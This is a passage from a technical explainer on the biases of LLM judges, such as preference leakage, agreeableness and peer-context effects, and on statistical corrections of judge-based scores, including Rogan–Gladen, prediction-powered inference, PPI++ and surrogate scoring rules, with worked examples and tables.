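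Models can also be related through their training data. Developers often train a student model on text written by a stronger model, and the student may pick up stylistic features that the stronger model, or a relative of it, later scores highly as a judge. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the judge and the model that wrote the text may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that each judge tested favoured the student trained on text that judge had generated. The effect was larger for smaller students and for certain types of question.

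Li, Sun and colleagues say preference leakage is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. Most laboratories don't disclose their training data, so an evaluator may not know that a judge and a system are related. Comparing how judges from several model families score the same system's answers could reveal an unusually favourable judge, but not if all the judges are related to that system in the same way.

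### Passing wrong answers

A judge that rarely rejects anything has a high false-pass rate. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call this agreeableness bias in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 models for feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, to help the students fix their mistakes. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. One of the six already had labels, and labelling the other five took about 200 hours.

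Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their e1 was below 0.04 and their e0 was above 0.75. This weakness was hard to see in the agreement rates because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts on 92.5% of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its J was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a judge with e1 = 0.04 and e0 = 0.75.

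One explanation is that the task is hard. To reject a piece of feedback, the judge has to work out what the student intended and what the code does, then find a flaw in the diagnosis or the suggested fix. If it misses the flaw, it will probably pass the feedback. If this explanation is right, the false-pass rate depends on how hard an answer's mistakes are to find, so it may differ between authors. Jain and colleagues also built a correction that assumes each judge's error rates are the same for every author, which they call a strong assumption. In their data, the correction reduced the largest error in a model's estimated score to 1.2 points. It is risky to rely on the assumption elsewhere, since false-pass rates on Li's software patches varied widely between agents.

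Evaluators can test for agreeableness by giving the judge answers that they know to be wrong. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, took one correct and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 benchmark questions and had four open-weight judges rate them from 1 to 5. Without a reference answer, the correct answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. With one, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. A reference answer is therefore a strong remedy where one exists. However, this test somewhat overstates the gain, because the correct answer was the reference itself, and recognising a correct answer in different words is harder.

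### Other material that the judge can see

In a multi-agent system, where several models discuss a problem before one gives a final answer, the judging prompt may include the discussion. Guerra and colleagues tested how this "peer context" affects judges' ratings. They had four open-weight models answer each question, read six statements from named people and answer again. The statements were all correct, all wrong, or half correct and half wrong. Judges then rated each final answer twice, once with the statements visible and once without.

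The judges reacted in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the visible statements were correct and lower ratings when they were wrong. In the fitted model, correct statements nearly doubled the odds of a higher rating, and wrong ones nearly halved them. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted.

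Earlier research found that majority opinions and signs of authority can sway judges. This could explain why a judge would agree with the statements, but the measure doesn't record whether the answer agreed with them. The opposite reaction might be a contrast effect, in which an answer looks worse beside correct statements and better beside wrong ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

The statements also changed the answers. A text classifier estimated the average probability that a final answer endorsed the chosen false claim at 14.2% when the models saw no statements and 32.6% when all the statements were wrong. If the judge also sees the discussion, its score can change because the answer changed, because the discussion affected its judging, or both. Hiding the discussion from the judge separates these effects, but it may also remove information that helps the judge. Guerra and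 colleagues recommend comparing ratings with and without the discussion and reporting what each judge saw. They have not yet tested whether telling the judge to ignore the discussion would work.

### What changes to the prompt fix

Soumik tested the five judges with the plain prompt and eight other strategies, including order swaps, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, repeated runs and combinations of these. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the benchmark's labels under four of the nine strategies. "Combined" means a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, run in both orders.

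| Judge | Benchmark | Plain prompt | Order swap | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
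| | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

No strategy was best in every case. The combined prompt gave the highest agreement on MT-Bench for three judges but lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Human labels on MT-Bench include ties, so a method that produces more ties can match them more often, whereas on LLMBar every tie is an error. Reasoning never lowered a score in the table, which made it the safest choice. According to the abstract, three gains on MT-Bench remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (Claude with the reasoning prompt, Claude with the combined prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined prompt), although one passage in the paper gives the number as two.

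Better agreement didn't always mean less bias. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49, which is still large. No strategy reduced the preference for length in every judge.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for other models' wrong answers, found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also saw slight increases in some cases. These results are compatible if reasoning helps judges recognise wrong answers in general but doesn't remove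 their preference for their own.

Yang and colleagues had more success with separate criteria. Their judges chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the majority of those choices decided the verdict. This was meant to stop one feature of style from influencing the whole judgement. Google's guidance similarly recommends a separate judge for each criterion. In the four strongly self-favouring models that Yang and colleagues tested, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, but by less than 20% on average in the other three.

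An evaluator who chooses a prompt because its scores agree with people's still needs to repeat the tests for length, style and authorship bias on the final prompt.

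## Correcting an average score with a labelled sample

Better prompts reduce a judge's errors but don't eliminate them. An evaluator who has true labels for a sample of outputs can measure the errors that remain and remove their effect on the average score. The main methods are the Rogan–Gladen correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI) and PPI++, a refinement of PPI. They can give different estimates from the same data, so this section applies all of them to one example.

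Suppose a judge passes 640 of 1,000 test items, a raw score of 0.640. The evaluator also has a calibration set of 200 other items, drawn at random from the same source, with labels from both people and the judge:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves a pass | 99 | 11 | 110 |
| Deserves a fail | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

This is the lenient judge again, with e1 = 11/110 = 0.1, e0 = 27/90 = 0.3 and J = 0.6.

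The evaluator could ignore the judge and report the human labels alone, which give 110/200 = 0.550. This estimate is right on average. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = 0.035. The raw score has a smaller standard error, 0.015, but it is biased. A correction is worthwhile only if it removes the bias and gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

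### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The oldest of these methods comes from medicine. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave the necessary adjustment. It rearranges the bias formula, p = Jθ + e0, to solve for the true pass rate:

θ = (p − e0) / J

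In the example, this gives (0.640 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.567. Subtracting e0 removes the score the judge would give a system with no good outputs. Dividing by J then undoes the shrinkage, since each point of true improvement raises the raw score by only 0.6 points.

The method needs a judge that does better than chance. If J = 0, the raw score equals e0 whatever the true pass rate is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula also divides by zero in this case. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure that can't tell sick people from healthy ones shouldn't count as a test.

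The corrected score would be unbiased if the evaluator knew the two error rates exactly, but estimating them from the calibration set introduces a small bias. By Lee and colleagues' approximation, the bias in the example is −0.0015, which is negligible compared with the random error.

The random error has three sources: the raw score, the estimate of e0 and the estimate of e1. An error in the raw score changes the corrected score by 1/J times as much. An error in e0 changes it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and an error in e1 by θ/J times. For n test items and a calibration set with m1 items that deserve a pass and m0 that deserve a fail, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

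[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² e0(1 − e0)/m0 + θ² e1(1 − e1)/m1] / J²

In the example, the three terms in the brackets are 0.00023, 0.00044 and 0.00026. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.051. The corrected score is less precise than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. The two calibration terms make up three-quarters of the variance, so a larger test set would help little. Even with unlimited test items, the standard error would be 0.044.

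Lee and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval using a method from veterinary epidemiology. To adjust for limited samples, the method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate, and about two passes and two fails to the test results. In the example, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.67.

### Why dividing by J amplifies noise

Random error in the raw score doesn't shrink along with the differences between systems. If the judge happens to pass 15 more of the 1,000 test items than expected, the raw score rises by 1.5 points. The correction divides this chance rise by J, just as it would a real improvement. With J = 0.6, the estimate rises by 2.5 points, and with J = 0.2, it would rise by 7.5 points.

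Errors in the calibration set have a similar effect. If the judge had passed 30 of the 90 bad items instead of 27, e0 would be 0.333 and J would be 0.567. The corrected score would fall from 0.567 to 0.541.

Small calibration sets can therefore produce very unstable results. Chen and colleagues simulated evaluations with 2,000 items, with as few as 20 labelled by people. When few items deserve a pass, a calibration set of 20 may contain only about three that do. The typical error in the judge's estimated sensitivity was then 0.3, so a true value of 0.8 could easily be estimated as 0.5. With a judge that was right 60% of the time on both good and bad items (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

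### Estimates below 0 and above 1

The Rogan–Gladen correction can give impossible pass rates. With the lenient judge's error rates, a raw score of 0.25 becomes −0.08 and a raw score of 0.93 becomes 1.05. According to Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to prevalence software, this happens when the observed rate lies outside the range from one minus specificity to sensitivity. In the notation used here, that range is e0 to 1 − e1, which is 0.30 to 0.90 for the lenient judge.

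A corrected score can fall below zero by chance. If a system gets everything wrong, its expected raw score is 0.30, and random variation will put about half of its corrected scores below zero. However, Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, treats such values as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. A raw score of 0.15 on 1,000 items would be about ten standard errors below 0.30, too far for chance in the test set to explain. More likely, the measured e0 doesn't apply to these items.

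Lee and colleagues clip the estimates, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This keeps the result within the possible range but doesn't correct a wrong error rate. It also introduces a small bias near the ends of the range, because it raises estimates below 0 and lowers those above 1 without changing the rest. An evaluator who clips a score should therefore also report the unclipped value.

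### Prediction-powered inference

PPI avoids the division. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For an average score, the correction subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set:

PPI estimate = raw score on the test set − average of (z − y) on the calibration set

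On the calibration set, the judge passes 126 items when 110 deserve it, so its average error is 16/200 = 0.08. The PPI estimate is 0.640 − 0.080 = 0.560.

This works because the two samples come from the same source, so the judge overstates the pass rate by the same amount on average in both. The evaluator doesn't need to know e0 or e1, or even whether the judge is better than chance. A useless judge makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula, called the "difference estimator". PPI extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and lets the analyst treat the model as a black box.

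With m calibration items, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + Var(z − y)/m

The difference z − y is 1 for a false pass, −1 for a missed pass and 0 for a correct verdict. Its variance is the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the average error, which is 38/200 − 0.08² = 0.184 in the example. The standard error is therefore √(0.00023 + 0.00092) = 0.034, slightly smaller than the 0.035 from human labels alone.

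The gain is larger when the predictions are more accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues used a computer-vision model to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. They needed 189 human labels to establish that the share was above 20%, compared with 449 when they ignored the model. In each of their applications, an interval that treated the predictions as true missed the correct value.

PPI can also give a noisier estimate than averaging the true labels in the labelled sample alone. This happens when Var(z − y) exceeds the variance of the true labels, because the correction then adds more noise than the judge's labels remove. If the judge's two error rates are equal and half the outputs deserve a pass, it happens once each error rate exceeds 25%, however large the test set. PPI estimates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, a raw score of 0.05 with an average calibration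 error of 0.08 would give −0.03.

### PPI++ and the efficient estimator

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this weakness by adding a weight, λ (lambda), that sets how much the judge's labels count. The estimate starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

PPI++ estimate = average of y on the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test set − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

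The judge passed 64% of the test items and 63% of the calibration items, which suggests that the test items are slightly better on average. If λ = 0, the formula ignores this difference and returns the human average. If λ = 1, it takes the whole difference at face value and gives the same answer as PPI. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, so the evaluator can choose the one with the lowest variance:

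λ = Cov(y, z) / [(1 + m/n) Var(z)]

The covariance, Cov(y, z), measures how closely the judge's labels follow the true ones. In the example it is 99/200 − 0.55 × 0.63 = 0.1485. The variance of the judge's labels over all 1,200 items is 0.231, and 1 + m/n is 1.2, so λ = 0.1485 / (1.2 × 0.231) = 0.54. The estimate is 0.550 + 0.54 × 0.01 = 0.555.

At the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

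[θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + m/n)]

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels. The first factor is the variance from human labels alone, and the second can't exceed 1. In large samples, PPI++ is therefore never less precise than the human labels. With small samples the guarantee is weaker, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few labels. In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found that PPI++ was essentially never worse than either human labels alone or ordinary PPI.

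In the example ρ² is about 0.39 and the standard error is 0.029. The last column of the table gives the number of human labels that would achieve the same precision without a judge:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 110/200 | 0.550 | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.64 − 0.3)/0.6 | 0.567 | 0.051 | 96 |
| PPI | 0.64 − 0.08 | 0.560 | 0.034 | 216 |
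| PPI++ | 0.55 + 0.54 × 0.01 | 0.555 | 0.029 | 295 |

With PPI++, the judge's 1,000 test labels are worth about 95 extra human labels. Even unlimited judge labels would be worth only about 125, because the judge's correlation with the truth limits the gain.

Chen and colleagues derived an "efficient" estimator, which has the lowest variance that a well-behaved method can achieve in large samples without further assumptions. It replaces each judge label with the average true label of the calibration items that received it. Of the 126 calibration items that the judge passed, 99 deserved to pass, so a judge's pass counts as 0.786. Of the 74 that it failed, 11 deserved to pass, so a fail counts as 0.149. Averaging these values over all 1,200 items gives 0.555, the same estimate as PPI++. Chen and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent in large samples for pass-or-fail labels.

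Their variance formula is the same as that for a weighted average of the human-only and Rogan–Gladen estimates, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance. In the example, the weights are 68% and 32%, and the weighted average of 0.550 and 0.567 is again 0.555. Rogan–Gladen alone uses the calibration set only to measure the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the fact that 110 of the 200 items deserved a pass, which is direct evidence about the true pass rate if both samples come from the same source.

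The quality of the judge determines how much the choice of method matters. The next table gives the standard errors for 200 calibration items and unlimited test items when half the outputs deserve a pass and the two error rates are equal:

| Each error rate | J | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
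| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

With an excellent judge, all three corrections more than halve the error of an estimate based on the human labels alone. With a poor judge, Rogan–Gladen is almost useless, PPI is less accurate than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ matches their accuracy because it gives the judge's labels very little weight.

### When the calibration set has a different pass rate

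Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) seem to disagree about which correction to use. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples from one source, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J. They prefer PPI++ or the efficient estimator. Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan–Gladen can have higher variance but recommend it because it stays unbiased when the test and calibration sets have different pass rates.

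Both results are correct, and they rest on different assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume only that the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets. They argue that this is realistic because evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt for both. The pass rates can still differ, since evaluators collect expensive human labels in advance, while test data often arrive later in batches of varying quality. Human labels alone then estimate the wrong pass rate. PPI also fails, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on e0 and e1. Its bias is

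(1 − J) × (calibration pass rate − test pass rate)

For PPI++, λJ replaces J, so the bias is larger whenever λ is below 1. The weight λ makes PPI++ precise, but it also makes the estimate depend more on the calibration set's pass rate.

The following table shows the results of applying the four methods to the calibration set from the example, ignoring random error in the test set. In the second column of results, the test items have a true pass rate of 0.80 but the judge's error rates are unchanged. In the third, the pass rate is the same as in the calibration set but the judge's false-pass rate on the test items is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

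| | Same source | Higher pass rate | Higher false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Raw score | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.675 |
| Human labels alone | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| PPI | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.595 |
| PPI++ | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.575 |

Rogan–Gladen recovers the right answer when only the pass rate changes, while PPI is 10 points too low. When the false-pass rate changes, both are wrong, but Rogan–Gladen is further off because it divides the unexpected passes by J. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* similarly states that, for medical tests, the method requires unbiased estimates of the test's accuracy for the application in question.

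A small difference between the two pass rates doesn't justify switching to Rogan–Gladen, because it has more random error. With the standard errors from the example, PPI would typically be closer to the truth than Rogan–Gladen until the pass rates differed by roughly 9 points, and PPI++ until they differed by roughly 6. A larger calibration set would lower these thresholds, because more labels reduce random error but not bias.

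The choice therefore depends on how the evaluator obtained the calibration set:

- If people labelled a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, the two sets have the same expected pass rate and the same expected error rates by design. PPI++ is the natural choice.
- If the evaluator deliberately included equal numbers of good and bad outputs, the calibration set's pass rate says nothing about the test set. Rogan–Gladen needs only the error rates, so it still works. It also suits a monitoring system in which the share of violations changes from week to week but the violations themselves stay similar.
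- If the test outputs come from a new system or a harder set of tasks, the error rates may have changed and none of the corrections is safe without new labels. The wide variation in false-pass rates between coding agents in Li's data shows that this is a practical concern, particularly for anyone reusing one calibration set for several models.

Comparing the judge's own pass rates on the two sets is a partial check. In the example they are 0.63 and 0.64, a difference well within random error. Rates of 0.63 and 0.78 would be a clear warning that the sets differ. But the comparison can't show whether the outputs improved or the judge became more lenient. These two changes can also cancel out, leaving the judge's pass rate unchanged.

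The original PPI paper already covers the case in which the class proportions change but the model's error rates do not. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the simple subtraction with an inversion of the error rates, which for two classes is the Rogan–Gladen formula. With this method, they used labelled images from 2013 to estimate how much of the material in about 330,000 underwater images from 2014 was plankton, which was present at a different rate in the two years. Their interval contained the true value. The disagreement is therefore about which features of the calibration set carry over to the test set.

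Evaluators can also correct for error rates that depend on a known feature, such as answer length. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting the score within each group and then combining the results. If the calibration and test sets differ only in their mix of features, and the evaluator knows how they differ, PPI can instead give more weight to the kinds of calibration item that are more common in the test set. Both approaches need enough labelled items of each kind, and neither helps with a feature that the evaluator hasn't recorded.

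### Tests on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on the six Chatbot Arena models whose raw win rates they had found to be biased. They randomly assigned 10% of each model's comparisons to a calibration set and the rest to a test set, computed the corrected win rate and its 95% interval, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. "Coverage" in the table is the share of the 100 splits in which the interval contained the true win rate:

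| Model | True win rate | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.850 | 97% | 0.210 |
| Claude-v1 | 0.786 | 95% | 0.262 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.621 | 99% | 0.178 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.358 | 96% | 0.193 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 0.300 | 97% | 0.256 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.209 | 99% | 0.267 |

The coverage is at or above the nominal 95%, so the intervals don't understate the uncertainty. They are also wide, since an interval of 0.262 extends about 13 points either way, twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Because the researchers split the data at random, the calibration and test sets had the same expected win rates. The experiment therefore shows that the intervals work on real votes, but it doesn't test the method's main advantage, robustness to a change in the pass rate. The evidence for that robustness comes from the algebra and from a simulation in which Lee and colleagues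 held the test pass rate at 0.5 and varied the calibration pass rate from 0.25 to 0.75.

They also asked when the corrected score would be more precise than a score from the same number of human labels on the test set itself. If judge labels are unlimited and the judge's two error rates are equal, those rates have to be below about 15%, and even then the corrected score is more precise only for pass rates in a range around 50%. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition for comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, so whether a judge is good enough for this correction can depend on the task.

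Chen and colleagues compared several corrections on newer Chatbot Arena data. They estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and between 41 and 49 human labels for calibration. The judges were weak on this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In some cases, the 90% intervals around the raw score missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits. Three equivalent methods, PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood, had close to 90% coverage, with average interval widths of 0.27 to 0.30. PPI's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, too wide to rule out much on a scale from 0 to 1.

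These results support the theory about which correction is most precise, but they don't show that the judges were useful. By the standard formula, a 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.25 wide. By the PPI++ formula, the interval would be only about 1% narrower at a J of 0.14 and about 10% narrower at 0.46. In a public summary for ICML, Chen and colleagues describe the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable than modelling the judge's error rates.

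### Correcting ratings

Each approach extends to judges that give ratings. Rogan–Gladen becomes a calculation with a confusion matrix, a table that contains the probability of each judge rating for each true rating. For pass-or-fail labels, the matrix has four entries:

| | True pass | True fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Judge fails | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Multiplying this matrix by the true shares of passes and fails gives the shares that the judge is expected to report. The correction reverses the multiplication:

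true shares = inverse of the confusion matrix × judge's shares

Applying the inverse to the judge's shares of 0.64 and 0.36 gives 0.567 and 0.433, the same answer as before. With five or six ratings the matrix is larger but the calculation is the same. The inverse exists only if the judge distinguishes the true ratings well enough, which corresponds to J not being zero.

Lee and colleagues applied this to their simulated conference papers, using 200 calibration papers to estimate the matrix. The table shows the average number of papers in each category over ten runs:

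| | Strong reject | Reject | Weak reject | Weak accept | Accept | Strong accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 150 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Judge's count | 40 | 127 | 322 | 312 | 157 | 43 |
| Corrected count | 54 | 150 | 280 | 265 | 195 | 57 |

The correction removed most of the judge's bias toward the middle of the scale, but it also added noise. The reported standard errors imply that in a single run, the corrected number of weak rejects would typically vary by about 37 papers, more than the judge's original error of 22. The correction is more clearly worthwhile for weak accepts, where the judge was off by 62.

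If the categories are scored from 1 to 6, the true average rating and the average from the judge's uncorrected counts are both 3.55. The judge's errors at the two ends of the scale cancelled out, just as false passes and missed passes cancel at the crossover. The correction would therefore not have helped an evaluator who needed only the average in this case.

When some ratings are rare, the calibration set may contain too few examples to estimate their part of the matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming that the judge is never wrong by more than a step or two. If the judge's average rating is a straight-line function of the true rating y, a + by, an evaluator who needs only the average can skip the matrix, subtract a from the judge's average and divide the result by b. With the earlier values of a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, an average judge rating of 3.75 becomes 4.5.

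The efficient estimator uses how good the outputs with a given judge rating are, rather than how the judge rates outputs of a given quality. Suppose the judge gives 40% of outputs a 5, 40% a 4 and 20% a 3, for an average of 4.2. On the calibration set, people's average ratings for these three groups are 4.4, 3.4 and 2.9. The corrected average is 0.4 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 = 3.7. The judge's ratings only sort outputs into groups, so they don't have to be on the same scale as the human ones.

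PPI and PPI++ also work unchanged for average ratings, but they may be less precise than estimating a separate average for each judge rating. PPI++ multiplies the judge's ratings by a single weight, which amounts to assuming that the true average rises by the same amount with each one-point increase in rating. In the example, it rises by 0.5 from a judge rating of 3 to 4 and by 1.0 from 4 to 5. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of unequal steps with a simulated judge that sorted outputs into three groups. The first two groups had true averages of 1 and 2, and the third group's ranged from 3 to 9. All the corrected methods had roughly the right coverage, and their intervals were about equally wide when the steps were equal. As the third group's average rose, estimating a separate average for each group gave the narrowest intervals, followed by PPI++ and then PPI.

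The two approaches to ratings depend on the same assumptions as their pass-or-fail versions. The confusion matrix still works if the mix of good and bad outputs changes, as long as the judge rates outputs of a given quality in the same way. But the average true rating at each judge score can change with the mix. If a new system produces more bad outputs, more of its 4s will go to bad outputs that the judge overrated, so the average true rating at a score of 4 will fall below the 3.4 measured on the calibration set.

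## Surrogate scoring rules: correcting the score of each prediction

The corrections so far produce one number for a whole test set, but some evaluations need a score for each prediction. A model may answer a question and state that it is 80% confident, or a human reviewer may estimate a 20% chance that an output deserves a pass. Scoring such a forecast normally requires the true label, but most outputs have only a judge label.

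Liu and Chen studied a general form of this problem, in which a forecaster reports a probability, nobody observes the outcome, and the only check is a noisy label with known error rates. Their surrogate scoring rule computes a score from the noisy label. On average, this score equals the score the forecast would have received from the true label.

### Strictly proper scores

The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score. In the version that Liu and Chen use, a forecast q receives

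S = 1 − (q − y)²

where y is the true label. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.96 if the output deserves a pass and 0.36 if it doesn't. (Forecasting tournaments often use 2(q − y)² instead, where a lower score is better.)

If the output deserves a pass with probability b, the expected score is

1 − b(1 − b) − (q − b)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = b. A forecaster who believes the chance is b therefore expects the highest score from reporting exactly b. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. Liu, Wang and Chen emphasise a second benefit in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, the 2022 journal version of the work: the expected score falls as the forecast moves away from the true probability, so average scores also show who forecasts best.

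### Why judge labels reward the wrong forecast

Suppose an evaluator computes Brier scores from the lenient judge's labels (e1 = 0.1, e0 = 0.3). A reviewer believes that an output has a 0.2 chance of deserving a pass. The chance that the judge passes it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.42, so the reviewer does best by reporting 0.42. On average, that report scores 0.756 against the judge's labels, while the honest report of 0.2 scores 0.708. Against the true labels, the honest report would score 0.840 and the report of 0.42 would score 0.792.

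For other beliefs, the best report also shifts towards the crossover at 0.75. Someone certain that an output is bad does best by reporting 0.30, and someone certain that it is good does best by reporting 0.90.

The distortion matters even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose half the outputs in a test set deserve a pass. One forecaster always knows the true label and reports 1 or 0. Another reports 0.9 for every good output and 0.3 for every bad one. Scored against the judge's labels, the first averages 0.80 and the second 0.85, so the forecaster with perfect knowledge scores lower. A judge with the same error rates for two systems shrinks the gap between their pass rates but keeps them in the right order on average. Brier scores can put forecasters in the wrong order even on average, because they depend on the size of each probability.

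### The surrogate formula

The remedy is to change how much a forecast earns for each judge label. Let S(1) and S(0) be the forecast's scores for a true pass and a true fail, and let R(1) and R(0) be the surrogate scores for a judge pass and a judge fail. If the output deserves a pass, the judge passes it with probability 1 − e1 and fails it with probability e1. The average surrogate score is then right if

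(1 − e1)R(1) + e1R(0) = S(1)

The corresponding condition for an output that deserves a fail is

e0R(1) + (1 − e0)R(0) = S(0)

These are two equations with two unknowns. Solving them gives the formula that Liu and Chen use:

R(1) = [(1 − e0)S(1) − e1S(0)] / J

R(0) = [(1 − e1)S(0) − e0S(1)] / J

To prove that the formula is unbiased, substitute it into the first condition. The terms in S(0) are −(1 − e1)e1 and +e1(1 − e1), which cancel. What remains is

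[(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0] S(1) / J

The expression in brackets multiplies out to 1 − e1 − e0, which is J, so the result is S(1). In the second condition, the terms in S(1) cancel in the same way and leave S(0).

For a forecast of 0.8 and the lenient judge, the two surrogate scores are

R(1) = (0.7 × 0.96 − 0.1 × 0.36) / 0.6 = 1.06

R(0) = (0.9 × 0.36 − 0.3 × 0.96) / 0.6 = 0.06

If the output deserves a pass, the average is 0.9 × 1.06 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.96. If it doesn't, the average is 0.3 × 1.06 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.36. Both match the true Brier scores. A score of 1.06 is higher than any true Brier score, and some surrogate scores are negative. A single surrogate score is therefore a poor measure of one forecast, and the method is useful only for averages over many forecasts.

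The formula puts the two forecasters back in the right order:

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score, true labels | Expected Brier score, judge labels | Expected surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always knows the true label | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Reports 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Surrogate scoring also gives the reviewer who believes the probability is 0.2 a reason to report it honestly again. The expected surrogate score is 0.840 for reporting 0.2 and 0.792 for reporting 0.42, the same as with true labels.

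Liu and Chen define surrogate scoring rules a little more broadly. The expected surrogate score must rise whenever the expected score under some strictly proper rule rises, but the two don't have to be equal. The formula above makes them equal for good and bad outputs separately, so the share of good outputs can change without biasing the scores, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

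The method extends to judges with more than two labels, such as "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Each true label then gives one condition, and solving these conditions means inverting the judge's confusion matrix. In a three-outcome example from Liu, Wang and Chen, the noisy label is right half the time and shows each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time. The surrogate score for a label of A is then 3S(A) − S(B) − S(C).

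### The corrected average as a special case

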